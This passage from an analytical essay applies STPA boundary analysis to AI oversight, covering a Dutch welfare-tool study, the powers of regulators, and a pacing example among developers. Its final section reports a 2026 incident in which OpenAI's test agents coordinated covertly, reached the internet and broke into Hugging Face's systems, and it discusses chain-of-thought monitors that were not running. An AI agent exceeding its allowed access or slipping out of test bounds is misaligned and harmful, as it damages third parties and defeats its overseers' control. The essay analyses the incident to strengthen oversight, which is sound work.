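Two three-hour mapping workshops followed, one for the municipal staff and one for the outsiders. Only two of the municipal staff took part, so six people worked on the map. Each workshop began with a 20-minute introduction that used an STPA of another welfare system. The participants then spent 40 minutes on their own, marking up the map and answering 11 worksheet questions, including where they would place themselves on the map, what was missing and what assumptions they had to make. They compared notes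 for another 40 minutes. The researchers combined the six marked-up maps into one and used it for a full STPA.

The participants' additions reflected their jobs. The municipal staff added the political bodies above the tool. The civil society advisers added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments and whether those assessments covered the current version of the software.

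The ombudsman's researchers added the least, mainly counsellors and support organisations that could help citizens. They were more interested in how the tool affected people than in how the system worked. One said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. They also asked whether citizens know which of their data the tool uses. A control diagram has no obvious place for some of these concerns, so the choice of STPA may have made this group's knowledge harder to use.

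### Which hazards the outsiders revealed

The study describes four scenarios in which the arrangements around Avola could fail. The scenarios draw on the outsiders' remarks and information from the city.

| What could go wrong | What the outsiders raised | What the city's staff or documents revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation and denies someone benefits | The citizen's data might be out of date, and the register does not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide | Caseworkers have the final say |
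| The tool keeps making the same error because nobody sees a pattern | It was unclear how the city handles complaints and what the error reports contain | Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and nobody tracks error rates |
| The ombudsman cannot answer a citizen's complaint about the tool | The study credits no outsider with a particular point | An impact assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them |
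| Critics lack the evidence to challenge the tool in court | The register does not say what the risk assessments found | The impact assessment gives no figures for errors |

The city's public register listed only "Yes" beside the data protection and fundamental rights assessments. De Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the municipality. Where the form asked about error metrics, someone had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Ulrich and Reynolds warn about "false guarantors", which offer assurance based on incomplete expertise. An assessment listed only as "Yes" could easily become one.

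De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards they found, which were wrongful denial of benefits, declining performance, and citizens' inability to contest decisions. This is convincing because the register contains so little information. But they did not compare their results with an STPA by experts who had the same documents and no outside participants. Such experts would have been most likely to miss the out-of-date data and the conditions in which caseworkers decide, though they might have found both. Expert analysts also differ from one another, so a fair comparison would need several teams with outside participants and several without.

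The study is also limited as a guide to frontier AI. Avola is a rule-based tool in one city, and the eight participants included no developers, caseworkers or benefit applicants. The ombudsmen and civil society groups were there partly to represent citizens. De Troya and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can recognise harm without expert help but often need it to make their case and obtain redress.

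The participants also had only a limited role in drawing the boundary. STPA starts with choosing the losses, the hazards and the boundary. The researchers asked participants to concentrate on the next step, the control structure, and gave them a partly drawn map. Participants could still widen the map, as the civil society advisers did with the channels for complaints. But the study shows more about how outsiders can correct a map than about what they would have chosen to map.

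### No obvious place to stop

One objection to involving affected people is that the discussion could go on indefinitely. Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, argued that nobody can properly design one component before estimating the whole system. But since any system can belong to a larger one, an analyst always has a reason to look further. Churchman thought analysts should keep bringing more of the world into view, but this is difficult for a committee that must meet a release date.

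Ulrich considers this a hopeless pursuit. He argues that the quality of an analysis depends on how openly people treat their boundaries, not on how much they include. Otherwise, the best analyst would be the one who took on the biggest problem. By his standard, a developer could stop at a fairly narrow boundary if it disclosed what it had left out and let others challenge the choice.

This reply deals with how wide the boundary should be, but the same difficulty arises over whom to consult. Ulrich acknowledges that choosing the participants is itself a boundary judgement that others may need to criticise. He again answers that legitimate institutions must eventually decide. A Dutch city has a council that can do so, but a frontier model may affect people in many countries, and no institution represents them all. A national regulator could still set a list of participants and a deadline, and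 publish the objections it rejected. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but people would know where it was and whom it left out.

### Participants without technical knowledge

Ulrich argues that experts and ordinary people are equals in making boundary judgements, because nobody learns from technical training whose losses should count or who ought to decide. This is his reply to the objection, which developers may raise, that most affected people do not understand the models well enough to help. The checklist from naturalsciences.ch is therefore meant for non-experts to use in questioning experts.

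Involving those affected works well for deciding how things ought to be, but less well for settling questions of fact. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot withdraw every copy. A participant who did not know this might count a recall among the safety controls and accept weaker tests before release. Experts therefore need to explain what the developer can actually control, and participants need some way to check the explanation, because the developer may benefit from understating its powers.

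Affected people might also make demands that nobody could meet. Midgley expected this when he helped run a planning exercise on mental health and criminal justice in Britain. The participants with mental health problems had all recently been detained against their will, and he thought they would oppose forced detention altogether. None did, and they were keen to discuss when it could be legitimate. This is only one exercise, described by one of its organisers. Its participants also had direct experience of detention, whereas few people have comparable experience of the harms that an unreleased model might cause.

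### Answers that nobody has to act on

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer could consult affected people and then release the model unchanged. If it did this before every release, the consultation might become one of the rituals that Midgley describes. The Dutch municipality cooperated and shared its documents, but de Troya and colleagues note that outsiders who want a fuller register still have to persuade the politicians who control it. Their study does not cover what the city did with the findings.

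They reply that mapping is worthwhile in itself, because participants can question the experts and the experts can reconsider their assumptions. Ulrich adds that people can use his questions without the cooperation of those in charge. If a company announces that its model is safe, anyone can ask who set the threshold, who did the testing and whether the company could have dismissed them. A refusal to answer gives people a reason to doubt the claim, even if they know nothing else about the model.

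Neither reply gives anyone the power to change the decision. Ulrich relies on legitimate institutions for that, much as Leveson relies on a designer at a higher level. Within its own territory, a legislature could require developers to publish their answers to the control questions before a release and to explain why they rejected any changes proposed by affected groups. Without such a duty, those groups would have to rely on public pressure, and whether that counts as control is disputed.

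## Whether influence counts as control

The four views disagree most about whether influence counts as control. Campaigners can embarrass a developer into changing its plans, and a developer that slows down may persuade a rival to do the same, but neither can force the change. If such influence amounts to "some control", Leveson's rule puts the developer inside the campaigners' system and the rival inside the developer's. Otherwise both stay in the environment, and the analysts may leave out any hazard that depends on them.

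### What a controller needs

Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a process from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. A room thermostat meets all four. Its goal is the temperature set on the dial, it can switch the heating on and off, its model contains the current temperature and a rule for how heating changes it, and a sensor keeps the model up to date. If the sensor breaks, the thermostat can still switch the heating on and off, but it no longer controls the temperature.

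Delays also weaken control. A process may respond slowly to a command, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals. A regulator that learns about a dangerous model three months after its release can observe the problem but cannot prevent the harm already done.

Leveson's list of controls is broader, and includes fences, insurance, self-interest, culture and the courts. She says people tend to turn to the courts when there is no regulator and they have no other way to make managers care about safety. She also repeats an explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, that when investment banks sold shares to the public, their managers lost their personal reasons for caution and the risk passed to shareholders who had little control over those managers.

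A culture has no goal and no sensors, so it would fail Ashby's four conditions. Leveson avoids a contradiction by saying that a control need not involve a controller. A fence, for example, keeps people away from a machine without observing anything. But her boundary rule concerns designers, who must be able to receive a safety requirement and act on it. Nobody can give a requirement to a culture, though managers can accept a requirement to change the culture. For drawing boundaries, the four conditions therefore apply to the people responsible for an influence.

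In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas define control more strictly than Leveson's list of social controls might suggest. They say that being able to influence another component does not by itself imply control. A sensor's high temperature reading can cause a controller to start a fan, but the sensor does not control the controller. Control involves purposeful decisions, usually some supervision, and often authority. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but does not manage the airspace. Similarly, a campaign group can provoke an official inquiry without controlling it.

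The STPA Handbook reassures beginners that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, the step that looks for unsafe control actions will miss it, but the later search for loss scenarios will find the same problem as missing or delayed feedback. That search can catch only mistakes about things already in the diagram. If an analyst decides that a rival's behaviour is beyond the company's control and leaves it outside the boundary, no later step examines how the company might change it.

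### Controllability and two water tanks

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, has a stricter notion called controllability. A system is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for this around 1960.

Take two leaking water tanks, each with its own tap. Let x₁ and x₂ be the water levels and u₁ and u₂ the flows from the taps, and suppose the levels change at these rates:

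x₁′ = −x₁ + u₁

x₂′ = −2x₂ + u₂

Engineers write such a system as x′ = Ax + Bu, where the matrix A describes how the levels change on their own and B describes which levels the taps affect. For two levels, Kalman's test is to put B and the product AB side by side in one matrix and find its rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can push the system. The system is controllable if the rank equals the number of levels.

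An engineer with only the first tap has B = (1, 0) and AB = (−1, 0). These point along the same line, so the rank is 1, and the engineer cannot change the level of the second tank. With both taps the rank is 2, and the engineer can bring the tanks to any pair of levels.

Leveson's threshold is much lower. If the hazard is that either tank overflows, an engineer with one tap has some control over that hazard and would put it inside the boundary, even though the rank test shows that the engineer cannot control half the problem.

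The result changes if a pipe carries the first tank's leak into the second. The second level then changes at the rate x₁ − 2x₂, even without its own tap. B is still (1, 0), but AB becomes (−1, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2. By timing the flow from one tap, the engineer can bring both tanks to any chosen levels at a given moment, though not necessarily keep them there. Indirect influence can therefore be control in a strict sense, provided the link is dependable.

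A pipe always carries water the same way, but a rival might respond to a developer's restraint by slowing down or by speeding up to take the developer's customers. The test also puts no limit on the inputs, so even a tap that delivers one drop an hour passes. It can show that a connection exists, but not that the connection is strong enough to prevent an accident.

### Six bodies against the four conditions

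The table below compares the bodies that oversee AI in relation to one process, a developer's release and running of a frontier model. The goal is to keep the model from causing serious harm. The entries are as of late 2026.

| Body | Goal | Ability to act | Model of the process | Ability to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own safety policy, beside commercial aims | Can retrain, restrict or switch off the model | The most detailed, but staff can misjudge what the model will do | Full access to tests and logs |
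| European Commission | Duties in the EU's AI Act | Can demand changes or withdrawal, and fine companies | Built from documents, tests and expert advice | Can demand documents and access to the model |
| US state regulator (California) | Duties in the state law SB 53 | Can seek penalties in court | Built mostly from what developers publish and report | Incident reports and risk summaries |
| UK AI Security Institute | Finding serious risks and advising on them | Can advise developers and ministers | Strong on the abilities it tests | Whatever access developers agree to |
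| Independent evaluator | Its contract or its own mission | Can report, and little else unless its contract allows more | Strong within the scope of its tests | Whatever access developers agree to |
| Campaign group | Its own aims | Can publicise, lobby and sometimes sue | Built from public documents and leaks | Public information, whistleblowers |

The developer comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it can rewrite its own goal. Of the outside bodies, only the Commission has substantial powers both to observe and to act.

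Those powers are weaker in practice than they appear in the table. The Commission depends on companies for much of its information, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that it had learned of some incidents from the press. Companies do report incidents, she said, but they do not always know what their own agents are doing. The Commission therefore cannot get accurate reports of incidents that the companies have not noticed.

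Staffing limits the Commission too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for the enforcement ahead. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and two other groups later wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

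Lawyers also contest the Act's scope, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. If a court ruled that they did not apply even then, the Commission would lose its ability to act in some of the cases where control matters most.

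### Blocking, fining, inspecting and publicising

"Power" covers several things in these laws, and a body may have one without the others.

| Body | Block a model | Fine | Inspect | Publicise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a refusal | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, including source code | Yes, apart from confidential material |
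| California | No | Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | No, but it receives reports | Anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, from 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Only by agreement | Yes, subject to its agreements |
| Independent evaluator | Only if a contract allows it | No | Only by agreement | Subject to its contract |
| Campaign group | No | No | No | Yes |

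The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The strongest is in the Commission's official text of *Article 93*, which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a request is grounds for a fine. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and information, and *Article 92* lets it test a model by appointing independent experts and seeking access to the model, including its source code. Companies based outside Europe must comply if they offer a model there, and refusing an information request can bring a fine on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

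The Commission has started with the lowest of these steps. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test a model itself.

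American law offers less. California's SB 53 is in force and carries penalties, but no state official can use it to hold back a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so in December 2026 the state has little to enforce under it. In June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counted Illinois's SB 315 among "recent and pending state laws", so an analyst should check that the bill has become law and when its duties begin before giving Illinois any power in a diagram.

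The size of a fine affects whether it works as control. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, a fine of 3% is €600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation would hardly matter to the same company, unless the publicity did more damage than the penalty.

Inspection gives an oversight body feedback but no means of acting on it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a proposal that OpenAI published in June for a federal law. It would require government evaluators to test the most capable models before release, but they could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the evaluators had the staff and tools to keep up. Days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or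 reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

Publicity works indirectly, through other people, just as the tap fills the second tank through a pipe. Its strength depends on whether customers, investors, voters or legislators react, and on what information is available. Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan, developers would write their own safety reports and decide what to leave out.

Several bodies can together form a controller even if none of them is one alone. Suppose the UK institute finds that a model has a dangerous ability and tells the Commission, which then asks the developer to withdraw the model. The institute supplies the observation and the Commission supplies the action. If the institute's agreement with the developer forbids it to share the result, the two bodies have no control, although each still has every power shown in its row.

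### Promises that outsiders cannot enforce

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The White House still has considerable influence, because it can embarrass a company that breaks its word or withhold favours from it, but the accord itself adds no power to block, fine or inspect.

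Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could improve observation a great deal, since evaluators could see a model during training instead of waiting for a finished version. But the companies could presumably also send the evaluators away, unless the terms prevent it.

European law can turn such promises into obligations. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and then enforce them. The American accord has no such step, so a diagram of AI oversight should draw the two kinds of promise differently.

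### Three developers and one limit

Even a body with full control of its own conduct may be unable to prevent a hazard that also depends on what others do. As an illustration, suppose three developers each work at pace 5, measured in an agreed unit such as the computing power used for training each month. Each can slow to no lower than 2, because it must keep some research going to serve its customers. Society can adapt safely if their combined pace is 10 or less.

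| Developers that slow to 2 | Total pace | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | No |
| One | 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 | No |
| Two | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 | Yes |
| All three | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Yes |

No developer can hold the limit alone, but any two can. This is joint control, which several actors have together and none has alone.

On a strict reading of Leveson's rule, a designer controls a hazard only if the designer's own actions can prevent it. Each developer's analyst would then correctly conclude that the company cannot keep the total at 10 by itself. All three analysts would leave the hazard out of their models, even though the companies could prevent it together.

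On a looser reading, a developer has some control if its actions make the difference in at least some circumstances. Each of the other two developers may slow down or not, which gives four cases. The developer's own choice decides whether the total is safe in the two cases where exactly one of the others slows down. If neither does, its slowing down is not enough, and if both do, it is unnecessary. Its choice is therefore decisive in half of the cases. Political scientists use the same measure for voters and call it the Banzhaf index. On this reading, all three analysts would include the hazard.

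They would still have trouble writing a constraint. One company cannot carry out "The total must not exceed 10." It could commit to keeping to a third of the limit, but if no other developer did the same, the total would fall only from 15 to about 13.3, and the company would have given up some of its lead without making anyone safe. A better constraint is that the company will slow to 2 if at least one other does. Two companies with this rule might each wait for the other forever, so they would have to slow down together and check that the other had done so, which requires feedback from outside each company's own boundary.

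An agreement between two developers is not secure either. If the third speeds up from 5 to 7, the total is 11 even with the others at 2 each. Under Leveson's worst-case assumption, the pair would have to plan for that, and would need either the third developer's agreement or somebody able to restrain it. Each company would also prefer to be the third, which benefits without slowing down.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that no developer can go below 2. If one developer could stop, the other two would make exactly 10 together, and the first could keep the total within the limit alone. A company that says it cannot stop may mean only that it would lose too much by stopping. Analysts who accept the claim without checking will make the hazard look less controllable than it is.

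Kalman's test would not reveal any of this. Every developer affects the total, which is a single quantity, so each developer on its own would pass a version of the test for that quantity alone. The difficulty is how far each can move the total, which the test does not measure.

Leveson and Thomas point out that in a sample diagram of an engineering company, four managers at the same level are supposed to coordinate a project, but nobody is responsible for the coordination. Three rival developers have no common management that could appoint a coordinator, as a company can.

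### The dispute over the pace of AI

Developers have argued over a real version of this problem in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable, and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

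This reasoning fits the example for the industry's total pace, since a lone developer that slows down leaves the total at 12. But the old promise concerned the company's own safeguards. A model without adequate safeguards is a hazard inside the developer's boundary, and Leveson's method requires the developer to prevent it whatever its rivals do. A developer can reasonably make its contribution to a shared limit depend on others, but it has a much weaker case for making its own model's safety depend on them.

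OpenAI took a different position in its June proposal, saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Khan replies that governments would need to be able to develop policy themselves, because merely approving companies' proposals would not be a democratic choice.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing evaluators embedded in companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta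 implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Several leaders agreed in public that the pace should be lower, but the one firm commitment two of them made was about observation. The evaluators could eventually show each company whether its rivals had slowed down, which the conditional rule in the example requires. However, neither company promised a particular pace, so the evaluators had no slowdown to verify.

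The US government, which has authority over most of the companies involved, declined to set a limit. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports the president's first response, and later in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord of 29 September covers how companies check themselves, not how fast they develop AI. His June order on advanced AI had also relied on voluntary cooperation.

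That position may change. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. EU officials hoped this would make a global agreement easier, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected it to take time.

### How each view treats the shared limit

On the narrow reading, a developer's analyst could leave out the industry's pace and study a hazard that belongs to the company, such as training models faster than its staff can test them. This produces a useful constraint that the developer can obey on its own. But the constraint does not cover a combined industry pace that is dangerous even when every company tests its own models properly. A defender of the narrow reading has to either accept that omission or adopt the looser sense of "some control", which puts rivals' decisions into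 the company's model and makes the view much less simple.

A single model of all of society's oversight would put the limit at the top and divide it among the developers, perhaps 3⅓ each. If all three were American, Congress could do this by law. No government has done so, so the diagram should show that nobody holds this duty. A developer in China would make the problem harder, because the limit would need two governments, each in the position of one company in the example.

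Scholars of polycentric governance would draw the boundary around the total pace and everyone who adds to it, whether or not any of them controls it. They would see the arguments of 2026 as the start of bargaining and ask whether the companies had somewhere to negotiate, a way to check on each other and some penalty for cheating. Even willing companies may need a government's help, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back as a cartel. The embedded evaluators would be more useful if they reported to a body shared by all the developers, since a company learns nothing about its rivals from evaluators who report only to their hosts.

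People who think that those affected should help draw the boundary would ask who chose the limit of 10. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover could want a higher limit, and a worker who expects to lose a job might want a lower one. Ulrich would keep this choice outside the developers' control. On this view, companies could agree on a limit and keep to it perfectly, and the limit could still be wrong. But the people consulted would also need somebody able to enforce their answer.

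### Evidence that an influence works

A company that changes course after a campaign may have been planning to do so anyway. The evidence of outside influence is stronger when the change is burdensome, the company had resisted it, and it comes soon after an outsider acted and in the direction the outsider wanted. If a company delays a release after an evaluator objects, then goes ahead once the evaluator is satisfied, the evaluator is working much like a controller, regardless of the terms of its contract.

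Removing an influence can also show what effect it had, as in Leveson's example of the investment banks. At Walkerton, the health authorities lost a dependable source of warnings when the province closed its laboratories. Something similar could happen with AI in the United States. OpenAI's proposal would have Congress replace the state laws with a federal one, and Khan warns that if this happened before the federal evaluators had working methods, nothing effective would replace the state laws. If developers then published less and reported fewer incidents, that would suggest the state laws had been working, but the evidence would come only after those laws were gone.

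An unused power is harder to judge. Companies might behave well because they fear the Commission, or ignore it because they doubt it will act. Comparing regions could help. If a developer delays a model only in Europe, or adds a safeguard only for European users, the law is the most likely explanation. Companies have so far answered the Commission's requests, which is evidence that it can obtain information. If a provider withdrew or restricted a model at the Commission's request, that would be evidence that it can block one.

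The best test of a voluntary promise is whether the developer keeps it when doing so is against the developer's interests. Anthropic's old promise to pause did not bind the company, because the company could remove it. The commitments on embedded evaluators deserve more confidence if the evaluators get access to training runs the developer would rather keep private, if one of their findings delays something, and if the developer cannot end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

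An analyst needs less evidence of influence to list a hazard than to rely on a safeguard. Listing a hazard takes little more than the time to study it, so a small chance of affecting the outcome is reason enough. Each of the three developers should therefore list the total pace as a hazard. Relying on somebody else's influence as a safeguard is riskier, because people may relax their own precautions. None of the three should count on a rival to slow down until it can check that the rival has done so, or on a regulator to stop a dangerous model if the regulator can only fine the developer afterwards.

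## One incident modelled with three boundaries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and Hugging Face stopped them before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. The incident involved a developer, a victim, a state regulator, outside evaluators and several bystanders. Analysts working for different parties would have to explain the same events, so the incident is a useful test of how much the choice of boundary affects their findings.

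### What happened and who knew

The first signs came during training, two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet, against OpenAI's intentions | One internal team at OpenAI, by late May |
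| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service, OpenAI rebuilds it, and cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders do not know about the agents' message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but nobody has identified whose agents they were |
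| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether the intruder affected OpenAI's data | Neither company has linked the agents to OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company | Both companies |
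| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | The public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

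Hugging Face did most of the early work. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It also reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial AI models for this, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI stopped the tests once it had traced the activity, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

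Only OpenAI has described in detail what its own staff knew. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the company set the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation from their remit. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their findings, but an evaluator that depends on invitations had to weigh its wording, much as in the invented evaluation agreement described earlier.

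Other reporting fits OpenAI's account of its late discovery. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports the same, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI also had little to gain from revealing that one of its teams had seen trouble in May. Metz and Stone's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, led with that admission.

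### Three short analyses

The three analyses below are illustrations written for this reference, not by the organisations involved. Each covers one hazard and one control action, while a full STPA would cover many of each. The regulator is California's because OpenAI is based there and the state already had a law on reporting AI incidents.

| | Developer | Regulator | Civil society group acting for affected third parties |
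|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Harm to outsiders, loss of control over the company's own systems | Serious public harm that the state could have prevented or limited | Exposure of outsiders' data, interrupted work, repair costs |
| Hazard | Agents under test act on systems outside the test | A developer keeps running a dangerous AI model without the state's knowledge | An intruder is in an outsider's systems, and the outsider does not know or cannot respond |
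| Controllers | Evaluation staff, security staff, executives | Legislature, Office of Emergency Services, attorney general, developers' reporting staff | Developer's incident staff, security staff of attacked organisations, suppliers of the AI tools they use |
| Control action | Let tests resume after a security incident | Require a developer to report an incident | Warn the attacked organisation |
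| Feedback | What monitors and other teams have seen the agents do | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use of models | Confirmation that someone responsible has received the warning |
| Unsafe control action | Leaders let tests resume without knowing what the agents have been doing | The state requires no report after a model breaks into another company | The warning comes too late for the recipient to limit the damage |
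| Left as environment | Hugging Face, other online services and their users, regulators | How developers run their tests, the victims, other countries | How developers train and test models, what the state keeps confidential |

All three unsafe control actions occurred. The developer's was to resume cybersecurity tests after the July outage, although an internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May. An analyst looking for the cause would find that this observation had not reached the leaders handling the outage.

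The analyst would also find that OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

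Under California's 15-day rule, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A high threshold can help the office avoid overlooking a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones, but this one excluded an attack that OpenAI called unprecedented. The company later asked the state for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

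The civil society group needs a different kind of boundary, because if it applied Leveson's rule strictly, it would have little to put inside except its own publicity. In this illustration it draws the boundary around the people the agents could harm and everybody able to protect them, as scholars of polycentric governance might. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but that was nine days after the agents got in, and Hugging Face had already contained them. Three days before the warning, OpenAI, which could have identified the intruder, had written to Hugging Face to ask about the safety of OpenAI's own data.

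### Shared findings and missing ones

An analyst could draw the following findings from the three analyses.

| Finding | Developer | Regulator | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The observation in May did not reach the leaders handling the July outage | Yes | No | No |
| The reporting threshold excluded the break-in | No | Yes | No |
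| Safeguards on commercial AI models held up the victim's investigation | No | No | Yes |
| The state keeps incident reports confidential | No | Yes, as a protection | Yes, as missing feedback |
| Nobody has to tell the people whose accounts the agents used on other services | No | No | No |
| Nobody has to tell other developers that their tests might leak too | No | No | No |

The most important finding is common to all three analyses. The developer did not notice the break-in, so it could not stop it, report it to the state or warn the victim. The analysts would still propose different remedies. The developer's analyst would run the monitors on every test, and the regulator's might ask for proof that developers monitor their tests at all. The civil society group might ask for a contact point where an attacked company could find out whether a developer's agents were responsible.

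The developer's analyst would probably miss that commercial AI models refused to process the attack data. Such refusals are a safety control on a company's products, and an analysis of its internal tests has no reason to include them. Hugging Face did not name the suppliers whose models refused, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security staff fuller access to its models, but this help came only after the incident.

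The confidentiality of incident reports is more awkward, because the regulator and the victims would classify the rule in opposite ways. The statute reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must consider risks to trade secrets and security when they do. Regulators could reasonably expect the exemption to make companies more candid. However, a victim could be the subject of a report and have no right to see it under the public records law.

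None of the three analyses includes a duty to warn the people whose accounts were used. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would keep notifying the owners of such services. That leaves each service to decide whether to tell the account holder. Hugging Face had promised to contact affected parties on its own platform, but it could not do this for other services. In the third analysis, the warning goes to organisations, so that analysis also leaves out the account holders.

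An analyst who thought of the account holders could add them to the third analysis in one line. One person wrote all three analyses, so a gap they share may come from that person's habits as much as from the boundaries.

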